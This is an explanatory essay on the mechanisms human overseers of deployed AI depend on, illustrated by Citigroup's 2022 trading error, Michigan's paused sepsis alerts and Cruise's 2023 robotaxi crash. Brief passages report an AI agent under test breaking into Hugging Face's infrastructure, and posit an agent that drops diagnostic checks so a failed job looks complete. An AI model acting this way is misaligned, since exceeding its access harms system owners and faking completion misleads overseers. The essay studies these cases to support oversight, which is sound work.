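# Pause points, logging, escalation thresholds and rollback: the mechanisms that oversight of deployed AI depends on

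## What people who oversee deployed AI need from the system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means appointing people to watch an AI system while it is in use and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals appoint such people for diagnostic software, banks for trading algorithms and robotaxi companies for their cars, and a growing number of laws require such oversight. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, defines it as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while they run, to reduce risks sufficiently.

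An *oversight role* is a person or body that oversees deployed AI. The main roles differ in what they decide and how long they have to decide it.

| Oversight role | What it decides | Usual time available |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether the system should go on running, and whether to take over from it | Seconds to minutes |
| Reviewer | Whether one particular output, such as a diagnosis or a code change, should take effect | Minutes to hours |
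| Ethics board or committee | Whether the organisation should use the system for this purpose, on what conditions, and when to withdraw it | Weeks to months |
| Auditor | Whether the system has behaved in use as its owner claims | After the fact |
| Regulator | Whether the organisation has broken the rules, and whether to order a change, a penalty or a withdrawal | Months as a rule, hours in an emergency |

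One person can hold two roles that sometimes conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker on paper.

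Hardly anyone listed in the table can look inside the system. To learn about it or act on it, they depend on mechanisms that its builders or owner put in place beforehand. The most important are pause points, event logs, escalation thresholds and rollbacks.

### The four mechanisms

A *pause point* is a place in a system's operation where it waits for approval before going on. The software prepares an action, such as a payment or a prescription, and holds it until a reviewer approves it or a fixed rule confirms that it is within a limit. If the system instead goes ahead after thirty seconds without an answer, the pause point only delays the action. Reviewers depend on pause points more than anyone else does, because without them they can only audit decisions that have already taken effect.

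A *stop* interrupts a system that is already running, whether by a switch, a company's decision or an official order. Using it safely requires a *safe state*, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm, and a *fallback*, a way to get the work done while the system is off. A safe state can stop being safe even when the software has not changed. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a self-driving car that responds to trouble by pulling over and awaiting instructions. This works while somebody is on board to notice, but may no longer work once the company uses the same car for deliveries. A safe state is even harder to define for software that does not act in real time, and the Dagstuhl group that studied job-matching platforms listed the meaning of "safe state" in that setting among its open challenges. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a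 legal study of powers to halt machines, argues that a stop is an institutional practice and the button is only one part of it. Somebody must also have the authority to press the button and know what evidence justifies doing so. The EU AI Act's provision for a "stop" button does not settle who has that authority or what evidence is sufficient.

An *event log* is an automatic, time-stamped record of the inputs a system received, the actions it took and the instructions people gave it. An *audit trail* is a set of logs complete enough for an outsider to reconstruct who or what produced an outcome. A bank that logs every loan its software grants still has no audit trail if the log omits which employee approved the loan and what the screen displayed at the time. Auditors and regulators need that trail because they have little else to use in a *post-deployment audit*, an examination of how a system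 has behaved in real use after its release. Good records can make the reconstruction very detailed. In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) notes that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of the agent's actions.

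Who writes the record also matters. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping a diagnostic check, and a record that showed only a completed job would hide the damage to the science. He concludes that the process that proposes an action should not be its sole approver and auditor.

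An *escalation threshold* is the level of a signal at which a case must pass from the machine to a person, or from one person to a higher authority. It needs a quantity that the system can measure, a limit, and a recipient with a duty to respond. Sterz and colleagues describe a version for classification software, in which the program produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a preset probability. If the set holds a single answer, the decision goes through, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. In the driving case that the Dagstuhl participants discussed, a remote operator oversees a fleet without watching any car continuously. The cars alert the operator in critical situations but make split-second decisions themselves. If the threshold misses a critical situation, the operator won't know about it. An ethics board has the same problem, because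 it may meet only once a month and knows about the system only what somebody has a duty to report.

A *rollback* returns a system or its data to an earlier version. It requires a saved copy that the faulty system could not alter, a way to tell which copy predates the fault, and a person with permission to restore it. Without rollback, operators and boards must choose between a faulty system and no system. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects no rollback can undo, such as a share sale to a stranger or an arrest. Banks can catch some fraud late, as Manheim and Homewood point out, because they can reverse the transaction. DeBardeleben would set the threshold for approval according to the possible harm, the uncertainty around the action, how easily it can be reversed, and the chance that the institution would notice a failure. In practice, this puts pause points before irreversible actions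 and leaves much of the rest to later correction.

### Knowledge of the situation and power to change it

The Dagstuhl participants tied the effectiveness of oversight to four conditions, which Sterz and colleagues had worked out the year before. In their definition, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has all four:

- *epistemic access*: sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risk is and which intervention would reduce it;
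- *causal power*: the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- *self-control*: the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which boredom or lack of sleep can take away;
- *fitting intentions*: the will to reduce the risk, with due weight for the other interests at stake.

Event logs and escalation thresholds give overseers epistemic access, while pause points, stops and rollbacks give them causal power. Their self-control and fitting intentions come mostly from training, working hours, job design and the absence of conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", means of intervention that only seem to work, for example because a stop button malfunctions or the workplace ignores the overseer's actions by default.

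They also take it for granted that an overseer knows what a stop button is. Even this knowledge can fail in an emergency. Perez recounts that in February 2026, riders at a metro station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Two of them briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later. The riders had full causal power and could see the danger, but they seem to have lacked the part of epistemic access that links a danger to the action that would end it.

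Manheim and Homewood define oversight more narrowly. They use *control* for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failure. *Oversight* takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. A pause point is therefore control, and a post-deployment audit is oversight. An alarm for unusual behaviour is also oversight, but it helps prevent failure only if the person who receives the alert has a control to use. In the law and at the Dagstuhl seminar, "oversight" covers both watching and intervening, which is more convenient when discussing the people involved. The narrower definition is useful for testing a particular deployment, because an organisation with excellent records and no pause point may well describe itself as having human oversight even though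 it can only explain its failures, not prevent them.

### The time budget

Some systems are too fast for a person to intervene in at all. Manheim and Homewood's example is the fuel injection in a car engine, which engineers govern with fixed limits. For slower systems, the harm that accumulates before a halt follows from simple arithmetic:

wrong outcomes before a halt = rate of decisions × share wrong × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

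In an invented example, a benefits office runs software that makes 600 decisions an hour, day and night. After a faulty update, 5% of them are wrong, which is 30 an hour. Staff need 40 minutes to decide on a halt and carry it out. If an alert reaches them one hour after the update, the software will have made 30 × 1⅔ = 50 wrong decisions by the time it is halted. If they discover the fault at a weekly review, 168 hours after the update, it will have made 30 × 168⅔ = 5,060.

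Suppose the office then drills its staff until they can halt the system in 20 minutes. This prevents ten wrong decisions in either case. That is a fifth of the total with an alert but only 0.2 per cent with just the weekly review, so a faster stop helps little if an organisation finds out about the problem late.

A pause point on every decision would, in theory, bring the error count close to zero. But if each case takes two minutes to review, 600 cases an hour will occupy 20 reviewers around the clock. An escalation threshold that passes on only the most doubtful tenth cuts this to two reviewers, but they can catch wrong decisions only if those are among the doubtful ones. The formula also counts all errors alike, though a single irreversible action can do more harm than thousands of wrong letters that the office can correct.

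Delay has organisational causes as well as technical ones. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied hazard analysis from other safety-critical industries to a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they modelled from public documents. One failure they list is a shutdown command that comes after the agent has produced the harmful output. This may happen because the decision procedure takes too long or because a signal sits in a queue before it reaches anyone. They also found that published sources describe an authority to pause or restrict a system without naming who holds it. Companies may well have settled this internally, but any that have not will have to do so during an incident, when time is short. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors should see figures for the time between alert and intervention,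 which would show whether the system can be stopped quickly enough.

### A pause point that did not hold: Citigroup's share order of 2 May 2022

A pause point can work as designed and still let a mistaken action through. The best-documented case comes from ordinary trading software. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024), the penalty decision of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, and the software built a basket of 349 orders worth US$444 billion. A data feed was down, so the field in which the trader checked the size multiplied the units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

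At 08:56 the system paused the order and opened a warning window. The window listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 lines without scrolling. *Final Notice* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority's parallel decision, records that 65 of the warnings were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, which a trader can. The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling through the list.

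| Control | Could the trader override it? | What happened on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders (above US$2bn or 200m shares) | No | Stopped 58 orders worth US$248bn |
| Soft blocks on single orders and on the basket's total value | Yes, all with one click | The trader overrode them |
| Final confirmation window, showing a total of about US$196bn | Yes | The trader clicked "OK" |
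| Entry checks in the electronic trading system | No | Rejected 7 orders worth US$7bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | No; a monitoring desk could release the orders | Suspended 242 orders worth US$163bn |
| Hard block on the basket's total value | – | Did not exist in London |

Both regulators stressed the last row. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on total value since May 2013, and the same block in London would have cancelled the entire basket. London's closest equivalent was the soft block on total value, but its message did not give the amount because of the missing data.

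In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the trader had causal power, since "Cancel all" would have stopped the trade, but the design of the warning window limited the trader's epistemic access. Limited access could explain why the trader dismissed the 711 warnings, but it explains less well why the trader also dismissed the confirmation window, which showed a total more than three thousand times the intended sum in a short table. The PRA observed that traders could click through the warnings "with ease", and a check that people can pass by habit is weak even if its wording is clear.

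The mechanisms behind the pause point also failed. The desk that normally monitored such orders was short-staffed because of scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warning appeared. The second desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. Its staff spent part of the time calling trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an email at 09:31 and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

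By then the trader had already found the mistake. At 09:07 a different screen displayed a position that made no sense, and at 09:10:30, after several attempts, the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup had sold US$1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about US$100 million a minute, and lost US$48 million. The trader took some ten minutes to detect the mistake and about three and a half more to decide what to do and cancel the order. If the halt had depended on the email, Citigroup would have sold roughly US$2 billion more at the same average pace. The two regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in all. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added the missing hard block in London, set at US$4 billion.

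### The objection that human overseers are weak

Cases like this support a general objection that a person at a pause point is a poor safeguard. The standard source is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support. People tend to defer to the algorithm, and when they override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green argues that requiring oversight then makes matters worse, because it legitimizes faulty systems and leaves frontline operators to take the blame for them.

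*Automation bias* is the well-established psychological tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it becomes more likely as the system gets more reliable, because it is then rational to attend to something else. A long run without bad consequences can also lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. Tiredness and time pressure add to the bias. They also point out the irony that organisations often bring in AI because people make mistakes at a task, and then ask those same people to catch the machine's mistakes.

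*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a system whose failure ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Under the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues, they were right, because someone without causal power or epistemic access is not morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that blames such a person has therefore misplaced the fault.

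Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed human check works, before they adopt it. He does not conclude that people should be taken out of the loop. The objection can therefore be read as a demand for better mechanisms, and there is some reason to think that better ones help. Sterz and colleagues describe a mixed research record that includes documented cases of operators catching automated errors. Practice on deliberately faulty outputs seems to improve detection, and requiring reviewers to form their own view before they see the system's output may improve it too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops and on research into how jobs affect the people who do them, adds that overseers need stimulating tasks and some autonomy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says in a 2026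 checklist that the effectiveness of oversight depends significantly on design, and asks for more formal and fail-safe processes where the risk to people is high.

A second reply is to let the machine stop itself first and bring in people afterwards. Citigroup's figures support this. On 2 May 2022, fixed limits automatically blocked or suspended orders worth about US$418 billion, while the two windows that relied on the trader's judgment stopped nothing. But somebody has to define in advance what a fixed limit should catch, which is easy for the size of a share order and hard for a wrong diagnosis, where the system would have to detect that it might be wrong. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats reliable handover in unusual situations as a myth, because most systems cannot accurately judge their own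 limits. Fixed limits also go out of date. One of Citigroup's automatic controls was meant to suspend an order when the share price had moved 5% since the order was placed. Staff raised the figure to 15% in the turbulent markets of March 2020, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 incident, during which the control suspended eight orders.

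## A hospital committee switches off its sepsis alerts, 2020

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model, following a decision by its committee for clinical AI. The model warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic patient records, first released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, says the hospital stopped the alerts because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising spurious alerts.

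### From score to bedside

The first version of the model is a logistic regression, which multiplies facts from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the sum into a probability. It produces a new score every 15 minutes. Karandeep Singh, the physician who headed the committee, explained in a hospital news release (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*) that the score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan set its alert threshold at 6, and many other hospitals chose 5 or 6.

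A threshold that low gives early warning but produces many false alarms. Even if the score were exactly right, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of 6 would not develop sepsis within the six hours. When a score reaches the threshold, the software only alerts the staff. A nurse or doctor has to examine the patient after each alert and decide whether to order tests or start treatment.

That reviewer may have less freedom than the design suggests. A news feature in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, describes a nurse named Hart whose hospital's AI system had flagged a woman for sepsis. The protocol called for rapid IV fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, but the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered a drug instead.

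### Why the pandemic made the alerts spurious

*Dataset shift* is a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives once deployed. Finlayson and colleagues write that this shift altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis at Michigan.

Suppose that 100 patients on a hospital's wards have a fever and fast breathing, and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. A formula fitted to such patients will give these signs a risk of 20%. Then 150 COVID-19 patients arrive with the same signs, and only 5 of them have bacterial sepsis. The true risk is now 25 in 250, or 10%. Although the software has no bug, the formula still puts the risk at 20% because its weights have not changed.

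Most shifts are less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues list new laboratory tests, changes in diagnostic codes, software updates and hospital mergers among the causes. Slow drift can matter too. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis than before and raised seven more false alarms. Staff might not notice a change of that size without measuring it.

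### What the hospital knew, and when

In 2020, nurses reported a rise in alerts to levels that "felt untenable", Singh recalled. The hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Wong, Cao and colleagues later made a systematic count in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They applied a threshold of 6 to scores from four health systems, including Michigan, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

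| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fourth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off alerts rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and sent their healthier patients home. But if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%. The additional 410 alerts a day came from a change in the patients who were there. They may have been sicker, or the model may have scored them wrongly. We cannot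 tell which from the counts, because Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. The word "spurious" therefore rests on the judgment of Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee. That judgment was still a reasonable ground for a pause because, as Wong and colleagues point out, even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short, and hospitals had built their sepsis routines around bacterial infection.

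In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), a sensitivity of 33%. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis.

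Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. Michigan Medicine conceded in its release, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the Michigan researchers objected to Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. In a later evaluation, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when the researchers used only data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment. Much of its apparent skill came from signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

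So the model missed most sepsis cases for at least a year before the committee switched it off, and the committee acted because alerts had surged. Nurses notice a surge in alerts during a shift, but the software shows them nothing when it misses a case. An oversight committee that waits for complaints will therefore hear about false alarms long before it hears about misses.

### The revised model

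Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different technique, combining many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the current international consensus definition. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

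Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with the lowest result at Michigan, and it beat the old version at every site and every threshold.

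| At Michigan | First version, 2018–19 | Second version, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (a level the researchers fixed in advance) |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13% |
| Patients flagged | 18% | roughly 19%, calculated from the published rates |

The two columns use different definitions of sepsis and different groups of patients, so the comparison is loose. It suggests that the new model catches nearly twice the share of cases with about the same number of alerts, but about seven in eight flagged patients still do not have sepsis. The 60% also excludes 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the researchers followed Epic's advice to discard scores from the first hour when no blood count was available. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42%. Another evaluation of the second version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level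 Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, likewise found six false alerts for every true one at its chosen threshold.

### What the committee needed in order to act

Michigan was better prepared than most hospitals. It had set up its Clinical Intelligence Committee in 2018, and the University of Michigan's *A crash course in AI* says this made it one of the first academic medical centres with a body to govern AI. To stop the alerts, the committee needed a signal that something was wrong, someone with authority to decide, a way to turn the alerts off and a fallback. The published evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

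| Requirement | What the sources document | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A monitored alert rate | Nurses reported too many alerts | That anyone was tracking the rate at the time |
| A named owner | The committee took the decision, and Singh chaired it | That this particular model had its own owner in 2020 |
| An off switch separate from the record system | The hospital paused the alerts | That the records, and probably the scoring, kept running |
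| Ordinary practice as fallback | Clinicians often treated sepsis in time without relying on the alert | That they coped equally well during the pause |

The first row matters most for the time budget because, without a monitor, the time to detect a fault depends on how soon busy people complain. Finlayson and colleagues ask committees to monitor their models' accuracy and to make reporting easy, with feedback so that clinicians know somebody has noted their concern. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes how the health system UW Health includes the alarm rate among the measures it uses to evaluate models. An alarm rate is easy to monitor because nobody has to establish which patients had sepsis. Monitoring it would have revealed the surge of 2020, but not the missed cases of 2019.

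Michigan Medicine's *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter* now requires every AI tool to have an executive sponsor and a technical owner before the committee will endorse it. A new model first runs in the background for six months, and endorsement takes a unanimous vote of the voting members present. The committee meets once a month, with extra meetings for special topics. The charter sets no procedure for suspending a tool, so it is unclear who may suspend one between meetings. If the unanimity rule also applied to suspensions, a single member could keep a faulty alert running.

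The alerts were probably simple to switch off, because the hospital could silence them without touching the patients' records. The scores in the 24-hospital study run to 25 April 2020, after the earliest likely date of the pause, which suggests that the software kept scoring patients in the background. Silent scoring is useful during a pause because it shows what the model would have done, which can help a committee decide whether to turn the alerts back on.

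The validation at Michigan gives an indirect measure of the fallback. Of the 843 sepsis patients whom the first version flagged in 2018–19, 660 received antibiotics in time anyway. The other 183 are those an alert could have helped.

### Off switches in 2026

Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, an Indiana hospital group, and other health technology leaders now want a kill switch ready before an AI tool launches. UCHealth in Colorado uses AI agents for scheduling, billing and administrative documents. According to a trade report on the blog Awesome Capital (2026), these agents have full audit logs, live performance dashboards and an immediate kill switch, and they cannot access medical orders. They start in a shadow mode and gain autonomy only once they have proved accurate.

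An off switch is of little use to a committee that has no authority to refuse anything. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) advises hospitals to give their oversight bodies real authority and ensure they meet often enough to keep pace with the technology. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a governance framework for heart diagnostics, goes further, recommending a named accountable owner, a log of versions and changes, and monitoring criteria that the hospital sets before deployment.

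Hospitals often don't follow this advice. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals, write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still using the first. A hospital that has never measured a model's performance on its own patients has no baseline for detecting a decline, so it will probably switch the model off only in a crisis as obvious as the one in April 2020.

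Hospitals also need to maintain their staff's ability to work without AI, or they may be unable to do the work after switching a tool off. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment. The Brooklyn Hospital Center, for example, requires staff to be able to perform a task without an AI tool before they may use the tool for it (DistilINFO, *Hospitals Fight AI Over-Reliance With Foundational Skills Rule*).

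### Switching the alerts back on

Switching off a sepsis alert can harm patients if the alert was helping them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients' risk of death was 19% lower where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. This is an association across many alert systems and does not show that Epic's model in particular worked. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* credits TREWS, a rival system from Johns Hopkins University, with lower sepsis mortality in a prospective study at several hospitals, and attributes much of the difference to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped to design it.

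The first Epic model flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, or about four a week. Nobody knows how many of them an alert would have helped, and staff would have had to check some 38 flagged patients to find each one. Still, at that rate, pausing even this model for six months would withdraw a possibly useful warning from about a hundred people. The case for a pause includes patients like the woman with the dialysis catheter, and the attention that false alarms take up. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

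A committee therefore needs a rule for restarting an alert as well as for stopping it. Michigan's charter has no restart rule, and the restart of its sepsis alerts is poorly documented. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the committee had decided to "decommission" the model. But Wong and colleagues report that all four of their hospital systems, including Michigan, were using the original version to trigger alerts until the new one replaced it, which happened at Michigan around November 2024. They do not say when or why the old alerts came back, but they do mention that they could not test both versions silently side by side because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care.

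The hospital could build most of a restart rule from its existing practices. During a pause, the committee could let the model keep scoring patients silently, have clinicians check a weekly sample of the alerts it would have sent, and turn the alerts back on once the alert rate and the share of correct alerts returned to levels set in advance. Otherwise, it could raise the alert threshold, retrain the model or retire it. The pause would also need an expiry date on which the committee had to decide again, because nurses no longer have a reason to complain once the alerts are silenced.

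## Robotaxis and their remote staff: Cruise in 2023, Waymo in 2025 and 2026

A person overseeing a self-driving car may have only seconds to intervene. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable* (Brown, 2026) recounts that the software detected the pedestrian but misclassified her several times and drove on without alerting the driver, who was watching a video on a phone. The driver was the only safeguard, and Uber had built in no prompts to keep the driver's attention on the road. Uber halted the programme, and the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed to both organisational and technical failings.

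### How a driverless car asks for help

Robotaxis carry no safety driver, so their operators pass difficult situations to staff in a remote centre. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from the car's software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). These might be about roadworks with confusing signs or a fire engine in the road. The agent sees live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The agent can then confirm the car's plan or suggest another, such as taking the right-hand lane through the roadworks. Agents do not steer or brake, and the car carries out the suggestion using its own sensors.

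The car's request for help is an escalation threshold, and its wait for an answer is a pause point. Both work only if the software detects its own uncertainty. Cruise, the General Motors (GM) subsidiary that competed with Waymo in San Francisco, had nobody watching each car continuously, so an error the software made with high confidence would not reach a person in time.

A car that cannot go on, or that gets no answer from remote staff, needs a safe state. Engineers call this the *minimal risk condition*. It means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but as Koopman notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

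Cruise's cars responded to a malfunction in several ways, depending on its severity. With a moderate malfunction, the car pulled over. With a more serious one, it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as intersections. If it lost its main driving functions, it stopped quickly in its lane. Stopping in the lane is simple but blocks traffic. Pulling over clears the road, but the car has to move, which is safe only if the software correctly detects what is around and underneath it.

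### Cruise's crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise (2024) later published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into the company's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the technical causes. The timeline below draws on both investigations and on Koopman's reconstruction. Time zero is when the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

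| Seconds | Event | Speed of the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps into the crosswalk ahead, against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocks her way | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
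| −0.25 | The software sends its first steering and braking commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her, and the software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops with the pedestrian underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car | Moving |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a second stop | Slowing |
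| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman reads Exponent's own braking figures as showing that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked when she landed in its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of about 0.53 g, which a car can reach on a dry road, but the car travels another 2.7 feet for every tenth of a second before the brakes respond. Koopman's reading allows for this delay and is plausible, though the margin was small.

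The second movement is less in doubt. Exponent itself wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated the severity from the kind of object hit and the point of impact. The car made an emergency stop and stayed in place if the collision was severe, and pulled over if it was milder. To locate the impact, the software used its most recent tracking of the object. In the last moments before the crash, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only a raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane. The software placed her at the side of the car, classed the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

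Even then the car had no need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. The dragging ended only because the pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, and a monitoring check meant for another purpose treated the mismatch between the wheels as a malfunction. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

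Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. The car dragged the pedestrian while performing a manoeuvre that Cruise had designed to reduce risk after a collision. The manoeuvre relied on an assumption about where the injured person was, and the software could not detect that the assumption was false.

Remote staff had no chance to prevent this, because the car stood still for a twentieth of a second and was already moving when they connected. If it had waited a little over three seconds, they would have been connected before it moved, though they would still have needed time to interpret slightly delayed pictures. One of the car's cameras showed the pedestrian's legs throughout.

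Koopman suspects that earlier complaints shaped the design. Cruise cars had repeatedly stalled and blocked streets in San Francisco, which gave the company a reason to get them out of traffic quickly. He recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, even if the public wants the roads kept clear.

Cruise instead updated its collision-detection software so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). This corrects the error that investigators found, but the software may fail differently in another unusual collision. A pause point after every collision would protect against unforeseen errors, but it would block some traffic.

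### What the records showed, and to whom

The car recorded nearly everything an investigator needed, including a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging. But the information spread slowly inside Cruise. One remote operator later described seeing the pedestrian on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. The remote centre nevertheless reported a "minor collision". Cruise's incident team graded the crash on that basis at 9:49 p.m. and did not raise the grade until 11:31 p.m. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood on the road.

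Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise spoke to the remote operators before an internal review, which held its interviews on 10 and 12 October.

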